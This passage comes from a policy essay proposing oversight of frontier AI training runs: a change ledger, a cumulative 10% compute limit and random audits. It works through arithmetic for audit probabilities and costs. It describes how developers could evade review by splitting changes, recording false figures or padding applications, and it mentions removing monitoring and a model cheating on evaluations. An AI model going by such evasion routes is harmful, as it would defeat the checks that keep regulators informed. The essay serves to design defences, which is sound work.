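| Pre-approved change plan | Routine changes may go ahead within limits, and after tests, that the regulator has already accepted. The plan expires after six months |
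| Random audits | An outside auditor examines one ledger entry in ten, chosen at random, and can read all the others |

Parts of this scheme resemble what OpenAI already recommends. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for requiring structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A ledger would show what had changed since someone last signed that documentation. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also recommends using write-once storage for records of AI agents' actions, and the same storage could hold the ledger.

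Monitoring is on the list because removing it saves compute, so a compute limit would never prevent its removal. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the first industry-wide capability limit to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The entry on tools also has a precedent. According to Blockport, OpenAI has committed to revising its model reports if new integrations increase risk.

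The list needs an exception for emergencies, like the one in clinical trials, so that a developer can close a security hole at once and report the change within a few days.

The change plan could cover routine work such as hardware repairs and, for the evaluation protocol, replacing leaked tasks after a side-by-side comparison. These changes would still go into the ledger, and any extra compute would still count towards the 10%. Otherwise a developer could label most of its changes as routine and keep the allowance for the rest.

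### Three changes of four per cent

Suppose the regulator has approved a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, and the developer then plans three additions of 2×10²⁵ FLOP each. Each addition would cost about $20 million at Pistillo and Villalobos's price.

| Change | Total added since approval | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longer pre-training | 4% | Free, with a ledger entry |
| More reinforcement learning on coding tasks | 8% | Free, with a ledger entry |
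| Synthetic data, and training on it | 12% | Needs approval |

A per-change rule with the same limit would allow all three changes. Under the scheme, the developer has to apply before making the third, and the regulator considers their combined effect. If the regulator approves, the baseline becomes 5.6×10²⁶ FLOP and the developer gets a new 10% allowance. If it refuses, the developer can add only another 2%.

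By the time the developer applies, however, the first two changes are already in the model, and the regulator may decide that it would not have approved the second. The developer should therefore keep a checkpoint from before each change so that it can go back. A cumulative limit cannot prevent a developer from making its most dangerous change first, so the scheme relies on the list and on regular tests against the approved version to guard against that.

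If the second change had included a new kind of reward signal, the developer would have needed approval at 8%. A decision by the evaluator during the third change to count cheating as failure would also need its own approval, even though it uses almost no compute. The regulator could then ask for the model's results under both scoring rules.

The scheme fails if the developer enters false figures, so someone has to check the entries. Suppose generating the synthetic data accounts for three of the last four percentage points, and the developer leaves it out. The ledger then shows a total of 9%, and the developer files no application.

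### What a random audit can find

If an auditor independently examines each change with a probability of one in ten, the chance of examining at least one of the eight pieces of a split change is 57% (1 − 0.9⁸). If the auditor instead draws exactly eight entries at random from a ledger of 80, the chance is 59%.

Examining one piece helps only if the auditor can connect it to the others.

| What it takes to discover the split | Chance with eight pieces |
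| --- | --- |
| One piece in the sample, and the auditor always finds the rest | 57% |
| One piece in the sample, but the auditor sees the connection only half the time | 34% |
| Two pieces in the sample, because the auditor cannot see other entries | 19% |

Letting the auditor read the whole ledger therefore triples the chance compared with the bottom row, and takes very little work. Raising the audit rate takes much more work. The auditor would need to examine about 31% of all changes to have a 95% chance of sampling at least one of the eight pieces.

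If all eight pieces are additions of compute and the developer records them honestly, the cumulative limit already covers them. Audits are more useful for entries with false figures and for changes with no common unit, such as eight small edits to the training data that together teach the model about viruses.

A developer that makes one large change and records it as small has only a 10% chance of being audited, far lower than the chance for a developer that splits the change into eight entries. The scheme could correct this by auditing every entry above, say, 2% of the approved compute, and one in ten of the rest. However, a large change recorded as below 2% would still have only a 10% chance of an audit, and an auditor can't sample a change that the developer never recorded. Part of the sample should therefore come from hardware or billing records, which the auditor can check against the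 ledger for missing entries.

The assessments OpenAI agreed to in November 2026 provide less access than this, and thezvi lists their limits in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR can set its own priorities in its first assessment, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so it would probably miss a change divided between that run and another. None of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Apollo Research, which has six people on site for four months, can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These terms may suit studies of how models behave, but an auditor of changes would need to follow a connection into any run and report what it found.

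### What the scheme would cost

At the same price, the run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP costs about $500 million. If it lasts 100 days, stopping it for a 30-day review could waste up to $150 million of computing time, more than seven times the cost of the change under review. The run should therefore continue as approved while the regulator considers the extra 4%. Even then, the approval may be worthless if it arrives after the run has finished.

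Developers already accept some delay. OpenAI says its new safety requirements slow its releases. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security for research environments also caused significant costs and delays. But according to Anews, OpenAI has cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. A scheme that applied to only one developer would give that developer a strong reason to avoid submitting applications or to lobby against the scheme.

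Staff who fear a penalty will probably record more than they need to. If engineers make 5,000 entries a year and an auditor checks one in ten, at half a day each, the audit takes 250 working days, or about a year's work for one person. Software could make most entries automatically and group trivial ones, such as repeated repairs of the same kind. Wollmann similarly suggests a simpler form for small mergers, which would let authorities learn of them without a full filing.

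The regulator's reviewers would also spend most of their time on harmless changes. US merger authorities received about 1,750 notifications a year in the period Wollmann first studied. According to Stapp, they blocked an average of 13 mergers a year before the threshold rose and nine afterwards, although they made other companies change their deals. Reviewing harmless changes may still be useful. In Wollmann's dialysis model, review is cheap partly because companies don't propose mergers that they expect the FTC to block. An AI regulator would get this benefit only if developers could predict what it would refuse.

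The scheme also encourages developers to request more than they need in their first application. A developer that plans to use 5×10²⁶ FLOP could apply for 8×10²⁶, then grow its run to 8.8×10²⁶, or 76% more than it had planned, without another application. Vague change plans cause the same problem. The regulator could demand evidence for the whole amount, attach stricter safeguards to larger approvals, and cancel whatever the developer had not used by a set date. A developer that needed flexibility would then have to accept stricter safeguards to get it, and one that had padded its application would have less to gain.

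### Which parts have evidence behind them

The ledger has the best support. The dialysis study shows harm from changes that the authorities had the power to stop but didn't know about, and the Colombian purchasing records show how linked entries can help identify splitting. Neither study is about AI, and the FTC's success with reported mergers also depended on knowing what to look for.

Czech contracts and US mergers also provide good evidence that some people aim below a numerical limit, which supports counting changes together and auditing the figures. The case for measuring from the approved version is mainly arithmetic. The FDA has used that baseline for years, but no study cited here compares its results with those of a moving baseline.

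The low-compute fine-tuning experiments show that a compute limit alone is not enough, but not that the listed changes are the right ones. One experiment suggests that a list of forbidden data would work poorly. The aggregation test for separate models is adapted from pollution law, where regulators disagreed about it for decades.

The 10% limit, the six-month expiry and the audit rate of one in ten are based only on reasoning. OpenAI's own idea of shared capability limits is no more developed. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki's proposal did not specify which safety milestone would let developers pass a limit, how to measure it or who would verify it.

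A regulator could improve on these guesses before making any approval compulsory. It could require several developers to keep the ledger for a year, then count how many applications a limit of 5%, 10% or 20% would have produced. It could also test the models from before and after each crossing, to see whether changes above the limit mattered more than those below it.
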